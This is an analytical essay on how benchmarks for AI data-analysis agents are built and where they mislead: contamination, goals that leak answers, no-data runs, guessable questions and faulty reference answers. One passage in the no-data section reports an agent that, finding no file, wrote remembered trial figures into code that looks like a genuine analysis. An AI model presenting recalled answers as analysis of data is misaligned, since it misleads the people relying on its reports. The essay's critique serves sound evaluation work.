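Other benchmarks try to prevent recall instead of measuring it. In DataClawBench, Zhang and colleagues replaced company names and stock codes and slightly altered the last digits of the figures, so a model can't answer by recalling a firm's revenue. In *EurekaBench*, Geng, Wu and colleagues (2026) let agents search the web but blocked the papers behind each task. That stops an agent from looking up the answer, although the agent may still have seen the paper in training.

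### Records that nobody has tidied

Real data contains faults that generated data tends to lack, because a generator includes a fault only if its designer thought of it. The roughly 2.06 million records in DataClawBench still have their original missing values, ambiguous names and inconsistent units. In one run, Claude Opus 4.6 calculated that a typical Chinese car maker's annual revenue was 51,601 times its total assets. It then noticed that some companies' figures were in single yuan and others in units of up to ten million yuan. After conversion, the ratio was 0.59.

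The 492 tasks come from the authors' consulting work for a think tank. One expert made a cleaned copy of the data and wrote questions about it. A second expert and several AI agents then answered each question separately, and a third expert settled any disagreements. This should make the answers more reliable, but the annotators used only the cleaned copy. If cleaning meant choosing between two conflicting records, an agent working from the originals could reasonably make the other choice and get a different answer.

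Each task also has *milestones*, intermediate results that a correct solution would normally produce. They show how far an agent got before it failed. One task asks for the score of the most attractive province for pharmaceutical manufacturing, based on four factors, including each province's share of relevant policies. Claude Opus 4.6 reached five of the eight milestones but gave Jiangsu's score instead of Shanghai's. Zhang and colleagues attribute the error to the policy shares, which it calculated from all 602 national policies instead of the 80 that concerned pharmaceuticals.

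That explanation doesn't work, because the task rescales each factor so that the lowest province gets 0 and the highest gets 1. The result is the same whether every province's count was divided by 602 or by 80, so the decisive error must be somewhere else. A missed milestone shows where a run first departed from the reference solution, but that departure may not be what made the answer wrong.

Eight models attempted the tasks in a scaffold called OpenClaw. In the table, a request is one call to the model, and the last two columns cover only the tasks that the model failed.

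| Model | Accuracy (%) | Requests per failed task | Milestones reached (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 63.4 | 18.9 | 45.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 45.8 | 41.8 | 33.6 |
| Minimax M2.7 | 41.3 | 32.1 | 33.2 |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 37.7 | 32.8 | 21.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 34.1 | 36.6 | 24.7 |
| GLM-5 | 33.3 | 19.1 | 19.5 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 26.3 | 16.0 | 19.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 23.4 | 11.8 | 18.5 |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that more exploration does not reliably bring more progress. On failed tasks, Gemini made more than twice as many requests as Claude and reached fewer milestones. However, this conclusion depends heavily on Claude. The correlation between requests and milestones is only 0.28 across all eight models, but 0.79 without Claude. Longer exploration may well help, and a stronger model may need less of it. The comparison can't show whether this is true, because the models failed different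 tasks and GPT-5.4 ran with its reasoning mode off. A better test would give one model different exploration limits on the same tasks.

A smaller experiment gives some idea of how much the untidiness matters. The researchers took 30 tasks that Qwen3.5-Plus had failed and removed the noise and irrelevant sources. The model then solved 20% of the easy tasks, 33% of the medium ones and none of the hard ones. When it was also given a full description of the columns, it solved 40% of the easy tasks, 45% of the medium ones and 20% of the hard ones. A benchmark with clean, documented tables would leave out much of this difficulty.

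### Choosing tasks to cover many skills

Real work is repetitive, so a benchmark that just collects it will keep testing the same few operations. In *AgenticDataBench*, Sun, Zhong and colleagues (2026) address this by first listing the operations that data analysts use. They used a language model to break 6,510 Stack Overflow solutions into 29,602 short descriptions of steps, then repeatedly grouped similar descriptions. Experts reviewed the resulting list of 433 *skills*, such as "Handling Missing Data".

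The researchers then turned to the Chinese financial technology company Ant Group, where 30 experts had put together 600 tasks from the company's work. Many of these differed only in their settings or datasets, so the researchers chose among them by repeatedly picking the task that covered the most skills not yet covered. This method always covers at least 1 − 1/*e*, or about 63%, as many skills as the best possible selection of the same size. After the experts had revised the selection, 102 business tasks remained, covering 155 skills.

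To cover the rest, the benchmark adds 242 generated tasks on public datasets about subjects such as healthcare and sport. A program samples a chain of skills that tend to follow one another in real solutions, and each time it chooses a skill, it becomes less likely to choose that skill again. A language model turns the chain into a task, which experts correct and solve. This took 960 person-hours, or about four hours per task, far less than replicating a study. But only the data in these tasks are real, since the questions were created for the benchmark and nobody needed the answers before then.

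Selecting tasks for coverage also gives rare operations more weight in the average score than they have in an analyst's normal week, because once the benchmark covers the common skills, another ordinary task adds no coverage. The best combination, the Codex scaffold with the model Kimi-K2.5, scored 48.8% overall, but ranged from 23.3% on real estate to 74.0% on loan risk. A company would learn more from the scores on tasks like its own than from the average.

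### Valid findings that count as wrong

An agent may find something true that isn't among the reference answers, and with real data there is no generator to test the claim against. To estimate how often this happens, Wang and colleagues sorted the claims that FIRE-Bench had marked as wrong. Only 4.5% to 10.9%, depending on the agent, were plausible alternatives to the published finding. Most of the others were irrelevant or contradicted that finding. This is somewhat reassuring, but the researchers assumed that the published finding was correct. An agent's claim might contradict it because the agent ran a bad experiment or because the published result doesn't hold under a different but equally reasonable design, and the percentages don't distinguish between these cases.

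Even a question with a numerical answer can be ambiguous. One DataClawBench question asks for the difference between the median profits of two industries. Claude Opus 4.6 answered 880,561,639 yuan and got no credit, because the reference answer is −880,561,639. Many people would read the question as the agent did.

A published finding may also be less certain than it looks as a reference answer. In DiscoveryBench's task on college completion, the reference answer puts the effect of socioeconomic status at 0.4995 for women and 0.4467 for men. It does not include the uncertainty of either estimate, which is needed to judge whether the gap is meaningful. An agent that checked the uncertainty and reported no clear difference could lose marks.

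Some benchmarks allow findings that aren't in their reference lists. The judge in *HeurekaBench* (2026), which uses open questions based on scientific studies, does not penalise extra findings unless they conflict with the expected ones. *DRBench* (2025), a benchmark for research on company documents, lets agents report five more insights than the reference list contains without losing marks. Neither rule rewards an agent for a new discovery.

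EurekaBench goes further by using 26 problems that scientists have only partly solved. Experts wrote 306 questions about what a good explanation should account for, and AI judges can run extra experiments to check whether the agent's explanation does so. GPT-6 Astra nearly matched the human scientists' solutions at predicting new measurements, scoring 47.4% against their 48.8%. On the experts' questions, the human solutions scored 69.7%, the best agent, running Claude Fable 5.1, scored 42.4%, and GPT-6 Astra scored 29.4%. Some of that gap may arise because Geng and colleagues based the questions partly on what human scientists had already found.

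*TruthInsightBench* (2026) uses a judge to score the evidence for whatever the agent claims, including a claim that there is no effect, without comparing the claim with a reference finding. This allows the benchmark to credit a new discovery, but it has no known answer that would reveal when a well-supported claim is false.

### Which source suits which question

- **How strong must a pattern be before an agent notices it?** Planted trends are the best choice, because the designer can change the strength and leave everything else alone.
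- **Can an agent cope with a company's own records?** Use real records with their faults left in, disguise the names, and have someone confirm that the answers are reachable from the uncleaned data.
- **Can it do the kind of analysis that researchers in a field do?** Replicated studies are worth their high cost here, especially if they appeared after the model's training cutoff.
- **Which operations does it get wrong?** A collection with labelled skills, such as AgenticDataBench, gives the most detail, though its average score won't predict success in everyday work.
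- **Can it discover something new?** A fixed list of answers can't show this. Experts would need to examine the agent's evidence and, where possible, test the claim on fresh data.

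## Writing a goal that directs the agent without giving the answer

A table usually supports far more true findings than a reference list contains, so an agent can do good work and receive no credit for it. In one InsightBench dataset on company equipment, a reference insight is that the HR department has too many computers per person. Pandas Agent reported instead that HR's computers cost 61,215 in total, more than its other equipment. A manager might well want to know that, but it doesn't match the reference insight.

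A goal can prevent such mismatches by describing what the reader of the report cares about, but it can also reveal the answer. The goal "Show that HR has too many computers per person" would lead every agent to the reference insight, so the score would no longer separate good analysts from bad ones.

Sahu and colleagues write on ServiceNow's website that a business analyst identifies a goal before starting to explore. InsightBench gives the agent a goal, so its scores measure how well the agent pursues a goal that someone else chose, and they depend on how that person worded it.

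### Two ways to write a goal

Sahu and colleagues wanted the goals in InsightBench to guide the agent "without revealing the ground-truth answer". Their annotators wrote SMART goals. SMART is a management acronym for specific, measurable, attainable, relevant and timely. For a data-analysis task, this roughly means that the goal should name a topic, concern something recorded in the columns, be achievable with the data in the table, matter to the business and cover a definite period.

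None of the five criteria prevents a goal from giving away the answer. "Find out why HR has had too many computers per person this year" meets most of them and still gives it away. The volunteers who checked the benchmark rated how specific and measurable the goals were, and a goal that reveals more may well be rated higher on both. The published goals don't follow the criteria closely. For example, the one about the "discrepancy and imbalance" of incidents across categories has no time frame and no measure of imbalance.

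AgentPoirot includes the goal in its prompts for choosing questions, writing code, interpreting the output and proposing follow-ups, so the goal's wording can affect each of these steps. A goal that mentions an increase could influence which plot the model draws and how it describes that plot.

*DiscoveryBench* has a more systematic method. Its authors start with a complete finding, hide its context, its variables or its relationship, and write a goal that asks for the hidden part. In the college-completion task they hid the relationship, which is that socioeconomic status has a larger effect for women than for men. The same finding could also produce two other goals:

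- With the variable hidden: which aspect of family background has a larger effect on college completion for women than for men?
- With the context hidden: for which group of students does socioeconomic status have the larger effect on college completion?

Some of these goals are harder than others. When the relationship is hidden, the agent knows which columns to use and only has to find how they are related. When the variable is hidden, it may have to try every column that describes a student's family. The best agent in *DiscoveryBench* that worked without feedback on its score did better on goals with a hidden relationship than on the other two kinds, and the paper attributes this to the smaller search. That is plausible, but a smaller search also makes guessing easier. An agent that never opened the file could answer "larger for women" with about an even chance of getting the direction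 right.

To hide one part of a finding, the author must decide exactly what the agent has to find, which makes an accidental giveaway less likely. However, this works for only one finding at a time. An InsightBench dataset has several reference insights, and a goal that hides part of one would direct the agent away from the others. A goal for the whole list has to be broader, which makes it harder to tell how much the goal reveals.

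### What happens with a generic goal

Sahu and colleagues tested how much their goals matter by replacing them all with one sentence, "I want to find interesting trends in this dataset." (Their description of the agents has "insights" instead of "trends".) AgentPoirot still received the schema of each table, and its prompts already included instructions to look for trends and anomalies. The generic goal added almost nothing to those instructions, so the test was close to running the agent with no goal.

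The table shows the LLM judge's scores, from 0 to 1, as the mean and standard deviation of five runs.

| Model | Insights, specific goal | Insights, generic goal | Summary, specific goal | Summary, generic goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.60 ± 0.03 | 0.40 ± 0.03 | 0.44 ± 0.03 | 0.33 ± 0.12 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.56 ± 0.02 | 0.38 ± 0.03 | 0.35 ± 0.04 | 0.27 ± 0.11 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.50 ± 0.01 | 0.36 ± 0.03 | 0.31 ± 0.06 | 0.25 ± 0.06 |
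| Llama 3 70B | 0.52 ± 0.04 | 0.35 ± 0.01 | 0.33 ± 0.01 | 0.23 ± 0.02 |

The drop in the insight scores is much too large to be chance. GPT-4o's score fell by 0.20, about ten times the standard error of the difference. The summary scores are less conclusive. GPT-4o's fell by 0.11, only about two standard errors, because its summary scores varied so much from run to run under the generic goal. The drops for GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-3.5 Turbo are about one and a half standard errors, so either could be chance on its own. Llama 3's drop of 0.10 is clear, and all four models' scores fell.

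The goal affected the score more than the model did. With specific goals, the best model scored 0.10 higher on insights than the worst. Changing from a generic goal to a specific one raised the score by 0.14 to 0.20. GPT-4o with a generic goal scored lower than GPT-3.5 Turbo with a specific one.

Sahu and colleagues also report a drastic decrease in ROUGE-1, a measure of how many words two texts share. That overstates the change for individual insights, where GPT-4o's score fell from 0.32 to 0.30, no more than the usual variation between runs. The largest drop was Llama 3's, from 0.33 to 0.27. ROUGE-1 is also a poor guide here, because a sentence about the wrong column can share most of its words with the reference insight.

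The sample code in ServiceNow's repository passes the agent a data file but no goal. Anyone who adapts that code to compare models should check which goal the agent receives, because a missing goal could easily affect the scores more than the difference between the models does.

### Better analysis or better aim

Sahu and colleagues conclude from the experiment that a SMART goal is important to the agent's performance because it steers the agent towards meaningful analysis. Without one, the agent presumably asks shallow or scattered questions and learns less from the data.

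Another possible explanation is that the agent analyses the data equally well under a generic goal but reports on other parts of the table. InsightBench gives no credit for insights that aren't on its list, so an agent could report fifteen valid insights and still score 0.40. Because the experiment only measured closeness to the list, its results don't show whether the agent analysed the data less well or analysed other parts of it.

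A more recent benchmark offers some indirect evidence. Chen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *WidgetVA*, tested agents that explore data by filtering, zooming and selecting in interactive charts, instead of by writing code. They classify each task by whether it states the target, meaning the kind of finding it wants, and whether it states the path, meaning the main steps of the analysis. Their examples concern a wind farm:

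- Target and path stated: compare the largest and smallest regions on average vibration and on the share of turbines with high vibration, and identify the region that is worse on both.
- Only the target stated: decide which of the two regions needs a maintenance review more urgently.
- Only the path stated: look at region size, vibration and unusual turbine records in that order, and report any noteworthy pattern.
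- Neither stated: explore the charts and identify something that deserves further investigation.

The next table gives the answer scores, out of 100, for tasks with two to six linked charts. The models had the most support the benchmark offers, including a library of suggested procedures.

| | Both stated | Only target stated | Only path stated | Neither stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 88.8 | 81.6 | 36.9 | 35.3 |
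| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 63.8 | 66.4 | 23.2 | 23.2 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 63.8 | 57.2 | 12.8 | 12.8 |
| People | 76.9 | 91.7 | 26.3 | 33.9 |

Leaving out the path made little difference to the answers, but leaving out the target cut the scores by more than half. People's scores fell about as sharply as the models', probably because people noticed things that were not on the list of expected insights, rather than because they became much worse at reading charts when the task was open.

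Another measure supports this. Chen and colleagues scored whether the final charts could support the answer, for instance by having the right filters applied. When the task stated the path, GPT-5.6 Luna scored 90.1 on this measure with a target and 88.2 without one. It had nearly the same evidence available in both cases, but its answer score was 88.8 with a target and 36.9 without one.

These results need caution because the human scores come from two people working on a tenth of the tasks. The scoring also differs. A task with a target usually has one correct answer, whereas a task without one has a list of reference insights and a stricter formula that multiplies several scores together. But the scoring can't easily explain the whole drop, because the same formulas are used for tasks with one chart and tasks with several. With one chart, people averaged about 82 with a target and 68 without,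 compared with 84 and 30 with several charts. A larger display contains more things to notice, so two people are less likely to choose the same ones.

The supply-chain simulation by Łabędzki and colleagues comes closer to changing only the wording. They gave 15 model configurations the same data with either a short prompt or one written to be unambiguous. The average score was 0.409 with the short prompt and 0.394 with the unambiguous one, a difference well within chance. The test could detect a real change, since weakening the signal in the data lowered the average to 0.225. However, both prompts specified the form of the answer, a list of supplier–product pairs. Once the form is specified, a clearer prompt seems to add little. This fits the idea that a goal helps mainly by telling the agent what to look for, but the simulation can't confirm it because neither prompt was generic.

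A direct test would be to run the same agent on the same InsightBench datasets with both kinds of goal and keep all of its insights, including those that did not match the list. Analysts would check each insight against the data and rate its usefulness to the company, without knowing which goal the agent had been given. If the insights from generic goals were more often false or trivial, Sahu and colleagues would be right. If they were equally sound but about other columns, the specific goal would only have directed the agent to the columns that the listed insights cover.

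Two further comparisons would need no analysts. The first would let the agent ask sixty questions instead of fifteen under both goals. If this mostly closed the gap in scores between the goals, it would mean that the agent could already find the reference insights but hadn't reached the right columns within fifteen questions. The second would remove words such as "increase" and "imbalance" from the specific goals. Any points lost would probably come from insights that the agent had been copying from the goal.

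InsightEval's novelty check could do part of this work. Zhu and colleagues have three language models judge each insight that does not match the reference list, and they count it as valid if at least two accept it. The check raised the proportion of accepted insights for every agent, with the largest rise, 13.3%, for the one running DeepSeek-V3. The judges see the goal, the schema and earlier insights, so they can tell whether a claim is plausible but not whether it is true. All the runs used specific goals. Repeating them with a generic goal would at least show whether agents then produce more plausible unlisted insights.

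On the present evidence, much of the 0.20 drop probably occurs because the agent no longer has the goal to direct it to the right questions, so 0.40 is a poor estimate of how well it analyses data when left to itself. The goal still matters, because a company that hires an analyst wants answers to its own questions.

### Measuring what a goal gives away

A goal can narrow the search quickly. Suppose a service desk's incident table has ten columns: opening date, hours to resolve, technicians on duty, open incidents, priority, number of reassignments, the caller's years at the company, length of the description, laptops issued and satisfaction rating. The author has planted one relationship, that incidents take longer to resolve when fewer technicians are on duty.

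Ten columns make 45 pairs. The two columns in each pair can move in the same direction or in opposite directions, so there are 90 candidate findings. One bit of information halves the number of equally likely possibilities, so choosing among 90 equally likely candidates takes log<sub>2</sub> 90, or about 6.5 bits.

| What the goal names | Example of a goal | Candidates left | Bits left |
|---|---|---|---|
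| No columns | Find interesting trends in this dataset. | 90 | 6.5 |
| The outcome | Find out what is related to the time we take to resolve incidents. | 18 | 4.2 |
| Both columns | Find out how resolution time is related to the number of technicians on duty. | 2 | 1 |
| Both columns and the direction | Show that incidents take longer to resolve when fewer technicians are on duty. | 1 | 0 |

Naming the outcome leaves nine other columns and two directions, which makes 18 candidates. It is usually best to stop here, because the agent knows what the service desk cares about but still has to find the column that matters. Naming that column removes another 3.2 bits, more than any other step, and reduces the task to a single comparison. The last goal leaves no uncertainty about the finding, so an agent could satisfy it by rephrasing it.

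The calculation also shows how a generic goal could lower a score without making the analysis worse. If each of AgentPoirot's fifteen questions examines one pair of columns, they are enough to cover all nine pairs that include resolution time. A generic goal leaves all 45 pairs open, and the questions cover only a third of them. An agent that chose pairs at random would then miss the planted relationship two times out of three, even if it interpreted every pair it examined perfectly.

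Real agents don't choose at random, and the candidates are not equally likely. Most people would expect more technicians to mean faster resolution. If that guess is right nine times out of ten, a goal that names both columns leaves only about half a bit of uncertainty instead of one. A surprising trend, such as cheap expense claims taking longer to process, leaves more to learn from the data. The count also ignores the size of an effect. An agent that already knows the direction still has to analyse the data to report that losing a technician adds six hours, so even a revealing goal can test analysis if the author requires a figure.

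### Goals that are both vague and revealing

One of InsightBench's goals is to "Identify trends and underlying factors or correlations contributing to the increase in TTR", where TTR is the time to resolution. Before opening the table, the agent knows from the goal that resolution times have risen. If the reference list includes the rise, as it does for another of the benchmark's datasets, the agent can earn credit by repeating the goal. Running the agent without the data would show whether it can.

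Zhu and colleagues criticise the same goal for the opposite reason. They list it among InsightBench's ambiguous goals and call it overly vague because it doesn't define its metrics, the dimensions to analyse or the period. They are also right, since the goal doesn't specify whether the agent should look at average or typical resolution times, which factors it should consider or which months it should compare.

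Both criticisms can be true because the goal gives away the descriptive insight but offers hardly any help with the diagnostic one. In the ten-column table, the word "increase" would tell the agent how resolution time changes with the opening date, leaving 0 bits of uncertainty. To find a factor, the agent would still have to choose among eight columns and two directions, which is 16 candidates or 4 bits. A single rating of the goal's specificity would average the two findings together and miss the problem with each.

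The goal about the "discrepancy and imbalance" of incidents across categories, which Zhu and colleagues also call vague, reveals less of the answer. It shows that some categories have more incidents than others, but not which ones. The agent still has to find that hardware has the most and that most hardware incidents involve printers. A revealing word does more harm when more of the reference list follows from it.

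For InsightEval, Zhu and colleagues rewrote InsightBench's goals in two steps. First, they gave OpenAI's o3-mini the table's description, its schema and the old goal. They prompted it to check whether the columns were relevant to the goal, whether the analysis was technically possible, and whether the goal was specific, unambiguous and measurable, then to write an improved version and explain its changes. Second, people judged whether the new goal suited the table, was feasible and was clear, and sent it back for revision if it fell below a set standard.

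This process should remove goals that no agent could achieve. But neither the model nor the reviewers had instructions to check whether the goal revealed the answer, and the benchmark's requirements make that more likely. Zhu and colleagues want each goal to state the metrics, the dimensions of analysis and the quantitative criteria. A model that follows this advice will name columns. It will also tend to keep any hint in the original goal, because the prompt contains no warning against hints.

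The published example is a dataset about who reports incidents. The rewritten goal is to use the caller and opening date fields to "identify any caller exhibiting a consistent upward trend in incident submissions". The main reference insight is that one caller, David Loo, reports far more incidents than the others, and that his number rises steadily. The goal supplies both columns and the direction of the trend, so the agent only has to find the name. The reference insights mention four callers, so choosing one takes 2 bits of information.

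The word "any" allows for the possibility that no caller shows such a trend, but describing one particular pattern in the goal still suggests that the pattern is there. This can lead an agent to report a trend in data that has none.

The goal is also too precise. Other reference insights for this dataset are that Loo's incidents are mostly about the network and that many have high priority, but the goal mentions neither category nor priority. An agent that follows it closely would examine callers and dates, report the trend, and miss these insights. A broader goal, such as finding out how the demands on the service desk differ between callers, would reveal less of the answer and cover more of the reference insights.

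It is not clear whether the rewritten goals help agents. AgentPoirot with GPT-4o had an insight recall of 0.53 on InsightEval, compared with 0.60 on InsightBench. But Zhu and colleagues also expanded the reference list to ten insights per dataset and used different judges, so the difference can't be attributed to the goals alone. To measure the goals' effect, they would need to run the agent with the old and new goals and score both runs against the same list with the same judge.

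### Practical rules

The resolution-time goal is easy to fix. It could read: "Describe how the average time from opening to closing an incident changed from month to month, if it did, and find out which recorded factors are related to it." This version is more precise than the original because it defines the measure and the unit of time, yet it reveals less about the answer. An author can make a goal clearer without giving away the answer by defining how to measure something and leaving out what the measurement will show.

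1. Name the outcome and define it, but leave the explanatory column for the agent to find. If the table has two plausible versions of the outcome, such as working hours and calendar hours, specify which one to use.
2. Replace words that presuppose a result. "Increase", "decline", "imbalance" and "excessive" all do this, while "how it changed, if it did" does not.
3. Check the purpose as well as the question. "Help us plan next year's budget" is harmless, but "help us decide whether to hire more technicians" points to the column for technicians.
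4. Leave out the steps of the analysis unless the benchmark is meant to test whether the agent can follow them. In WidgetVA, leaving them out had little effect on the answers.
5. Compare the goal with each reference insight separately, and write down what the agent still has to discover. If the answer is nothing, reword the goal or stop giving credit for that insight.
6. Make sure that the goal gives the agent a reason to look for every insight on the list. Remove any that it doesn't, or widen the goal.
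7. Show the goal and the column names to someone who knows the subject but has not seen the data, and ask what they expect the findings to be. If they can name most of the list, the goal or the planted trend is too obvious.
8. Publish the exact goal with the scores, and run the agent with a generic goal as well, so that readers can see how much of the result depends on the wording.

The second rule has a reasonable exception. Managers often ask for an analysis because they have already noticed something, so a question like "Why are our resolution times going up?" is natural. Rewriting all such questions in neutral language would make a benchmark less realistic. A benchmark can keep them if it treats the increase as information given to the agent and awards points only for explaining it.

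## Checking tasks for leaked, guessable and wrong answers

Even when a task's goal is carefully worded, an agent may be able to guess the finding without opening the file, or the finding on the reference list may be wrong. Neither problem shows up in an ordinary score, so benchmark builders have to check for them separately.

### Running the agent without the data

The easiest check is a no-data run, in which the agent gets the task text but not the data files. Any correct answers must come from the wording of the task, what the model learned in training, or luck.

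*DSGym* (Nie, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested models on three benchmarks without the data files. DSGym is software that runs tasks from different benchmarks in the same isolated environment. Without the files, average performance fell by 86.8% on DAEval, but by only 44.4% on DiscoveryBench and 40.5% on QRData. These are probably relative drops, because the larger models score between 82% and 93% on a cleaned version of DAEval. A fall of 86.8 percentage points would leave almost nothing, yet *DSGym* describes the remaining accuracy as substantial on all three benchmarks. If so, a model that gets 60% of QRData right with the files would get about 36% right without them.

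Part of the difference comes from the form of the answers. Many DAEval questions require exact values that are hard to guess, such as a p-value to four decimal places. QRData includes multiple-choice questions, and an agent that picks at random from three options will be right a third of the time. A no-data score should therefore be compared with the score for random guessing, not with zero.

An agent without the data can use background knowledge to do better than random guessing. One QRData question is whether a variable called "smoke" is numerical or categorical. Without the file, an agent answered "categorical", because a column with that name usually records whether someone smokes. Another question is whether more patients became free of pain after acupuncture or in the control group. The agent searched for a data file, found none, and recognised the trial from a statistics textbook.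 It wrote the published figures (10 of 43 patients and 2 of 46) into its code, calculated the two percentages and gave the right answer. The code looks like an ordinary analysis except that it never loads a file.

Nie and colleagues removed such questions by running five leading models without giving them the data and dropping every task that at least three of them solved. The paper's accuracy figures and its total of 972 analysis tasks imply that 251 of QRData's 411 questions and 181 of DAEval's 257 remained after this filter and an earlier manual clean-up.

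The filter will also drop some sound questions by chance. If five models guess independently and at random, at least three will be right 50% of the time on a question with two options, 21% with three options and 10% with four. Some guessable questions will get through too. A question that each model guesses correctly 40% of the time will pass the filter about two times in three. Running each model several times, with the options in a different order each time, would give a better estimate of how guessable a question is.

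Anyone who runs this check on InsightBench also has to decide what counts as data, because AgentPoirot's schema includes averages and sample values from the file. A strict no-data run would keep the goal and column names but leave out the averages and sample values.

### Correct guesses and genuine analysis

If an agent answers correctly without the data file, it could have guessed the answer when it had the file, but this doesn't show that it did. For example, an agent could guess that the variable in the smoking data is categorical, but it would also find this out by opening the file.

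When Nie and colleagues removed the guessable questions from QRData, every model's accuracy fell, in one case by about 21% of its previous value, and the small open models lost the most. They infer that shortcuts had contributed to the earlier scores. That may be true, but guessable questions also tend to be easy, so removing them can lower the score of an agent that always analyses the data properly. Suppose such an agent answers 60 of 100 questions correctly, including 27 of the 30 guessable ones. Without those 30, it has 33 right out of 70, so its accuracy falls from 60% to 47%, a relative drop of about 21%.

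Planted trends allow a more direct test. The builder can generate two versions of the same incident table, one with resolution times rising and one with them falling, and give the agent the same neutral goal for both. An agent that uses the data will change its answer, while one that guesses will usually give the same answer twice and get one wrong. A benchmark could keep its guessable questions and give credit only when the agent gets both versions right.

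The result of a no-data run also depends on which model is tested. Nie and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on 2,000 examples that other agents had produced by exploring the data files of QRData and DABstep. Its score on the hard DABstep questions rose from 2.9% to 33.1%, higher than GPT-5's 28.3%. Some of that gain could come from learning the contents of the files, such as the payment company's fee rules, instead of learning to analyse data. The model's accuracy fell less than that of other small models when the guessable questions were removed, but this doesn't rule out that it had learned the files' contents, because the filter used other models to decide what was guessable. The model's improvement from 6.7% to 21.1% on DSBio, a set of 90 bioinformatics tasks based on different data, is better evidence of a general skill.

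Prediction tasks need a different baseline, since an agent can produce a valid set of predictions by entering the same value everywhere. In one competition on the data science website Kaggle, entrants had to estimate the position and angle of every car in a set of street photographs. GPT-5.1 couldn't load an image-processing library, so it predicted 11 identical cars in every photograph, using median values from the training data. The submission was valid and beat about 5% of the others. Across 54 of the harder competitions, GPT-5.1 with high reasoning effort produced valid submissions 86% of the time but beat the median entrant only 14% of the time.

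Nie and colleagues attribute results like these partly to a "simplicity bias", meaning that agents settle for the first approach that works. But an agent can also choose a simple method after comparing alternatives. In a competition to forecast visits to Wikipedia pages, the same model tested several simple forecasts on past data, found that the median of the last 30 days worked best, and beat 51% of entries. Nie and colleagues still classify this as a low-effort method. Publishing the score of a constant prediction beside the agent's score would show how much the agent had added.

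### Telling a leak from a good guess

When an agent gets a task right without access to the data, the goal may have contained the answer, or the answer may be what any informed person would expect. Rewording the goal fixes a leak but doesn't make a predictable answer harder to guess.

*GenoMAS* (Liu, Li and Wang, 2025) reports severe leaks in part of DiscoveryBench. The paper presents a team of language-model agents built mainly to analyse gene data, and also tests it on DiscoveryBench's 20 public biology tasks. Ten of these tasks are about the evolution of freshwater fish, and ten are about how non-native plants arrive in new places. For comparison, Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered the same questions without doing any analysis, and an LLM judge scored every answer from 0 to 100.

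This baseline scored about 70 on nine of the tasks by repeating what the question had already stated, and about 1.5 on the other 11. The reference hypotheses themselves scored only 85 when the judge compared them with identical copies, so 70 is closer to full marks than it looks.

The paper compares the systems on the 11 tasks alone. The last column of the table below shows what the averages over all 20 tasks would have been if every system had scored 70 on the other nine.

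| System | Score on the 11 tasks | Hypothetical score on all 20 |
|---|---|---|
| GenoMAS | 29.4 | 47.7 |
| Agent that repairs its own code | 13.6 | 39.0 |
| DiscoveryBench's coder agent | 8.1 | 36.0 |
| No analysis | 1.5 | 32.3 |

Including the leaked tasks would make all the systems look more capable and more alike. GenoMAS would appear about a third better than DiscoveryBench's own agent, although its score on the remaining tasks was more than three times as high.

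However, Liu, Li and Wang chose the 11 tasks because the baseline had failed them, so its score of 1.5 was bound to be low. Some of the failures may have been bad luck, so the score is a poor estimate of how the baseline would do on similar new tasks. It would be fairer to sort the tasks with one set of no-data runs and measure the baseline with another.

Eleven tasks is also a very small sample. A single task going from 0 to 85 would change the average by almost 8 points, so GenoMAS's 16-point lead over the agent that repairs its own code could come from two tasks. GenoMAS's score of only 11.1 without its planning step should be read with the same caution.

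The split doesn't fully separate leaks from background knowledge either. The authors attribute the nine successes to leaks, and they point out that many of the questions name the variables and some give the direction of the relationship. But Claude may also have known something about fish or plants. A second no-data run, with the hints removed from the goal, would help to tell these apart. For planted trends like those in InsightBench, the results might look like this:

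| Reference insight | Correct with the original goal | Correct with a neutral goal | Likely source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resolution times rose | Always | About half the time | The word "increase" in the goal |
| Incidents take longer when fewer technicians are on duty | Usually | Usually | Common sense |
| Cheap expense claims take longer to process | Rarely | Rarely | The agent needs the data |

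The builder could fix the task about technicians by requiring answers to give the size of the effect, or by planting a less predictable relationship. A model that remembers a published result would also do well with both goals. Renaming the columns is one way to check whether a model is relying on memory.

Even new tasks can have guessable answers. In one DSBio question about the aorta, the body's main artery, the agent has to identify the cell type that best matches the largest cluster in the data. The answer is smooth muscle, which a biologist could guess because the wall of the aorta contains so much of it. Another DSBio question has four percentages to choose from, so an agent could pick the right one by chance. Nie and colleagues describe their filter as a step for existing benchmarks, but it would be worth applying to their own tasks too.

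### Auditing the reference answers

A no-data run is informative only if the reference answer is right. An agent without the data will usually fail to match a wrong reference answer, so the task will appear to depend on the data. This is a good reason to correct the answers before filtering the tasks, as Nie and colleagues did.

Sahu and colleagues gave 20 volunteers a questionnaire about InsightBench's reference notebooks, and the average rating was 4 out of 5. It covered how clear the dataset description was, how well the code answered each question, how well the insights fitted the goal, and whether the summary included the main findings. The volunteers' comments led to some improvements.

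A later audit by Zhu and colleagues was much less favourable. They ran AgentPoirot on a random sample of 50 InsightBench items and examined the goals, questions and insights. They found items with no goal, no table or no insight, and sorted the errors into five types. The last column of the table is an assessment of how each error would affect an agent's score.

| Error | Example | Likely effect |
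|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous goal | Find the "discrepancy and imbalance" of incidents across categories | A good agent may analyse something else |
| Undefined type | A question labelled "comparative", which isn't one of the four types | Distorts only the scores for each type |
| Faulty question | A comparison of departments, for a table with no department column | The agent can't obtain the expected answer |
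| Illogical insight | "Insufficient data" on cost-reduction goals, though the table includes them | An agent that reports a real trend loses marks |
| Repeated insight | Two statements that most hardware incidents involve printers | One finding counts twice |

Not all of these are clear-cut. The example of an illogical insight concerns trends in how the company allocates resources to cost-reduction goals. The audit shows that the table contains such goals, but the table may not record the resources allocated to them, so the original insight could be right.

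The audit and the volunteers' ratings can both be accurate, because an average rating hides individual faults. If nine items out of ten average 4.3 and the tenth gets a 1, the overall average is still about 4. The volunteers were also reading finished notebooks, and a question about departments looks sensible until someone compares it with the list of columns. Finally, the two groups of researchers had different standards for a good goal. The goal about "discrepancy and imbalance" is almost word for word the one Sahu and colleagues present as an example of a SMART goal.

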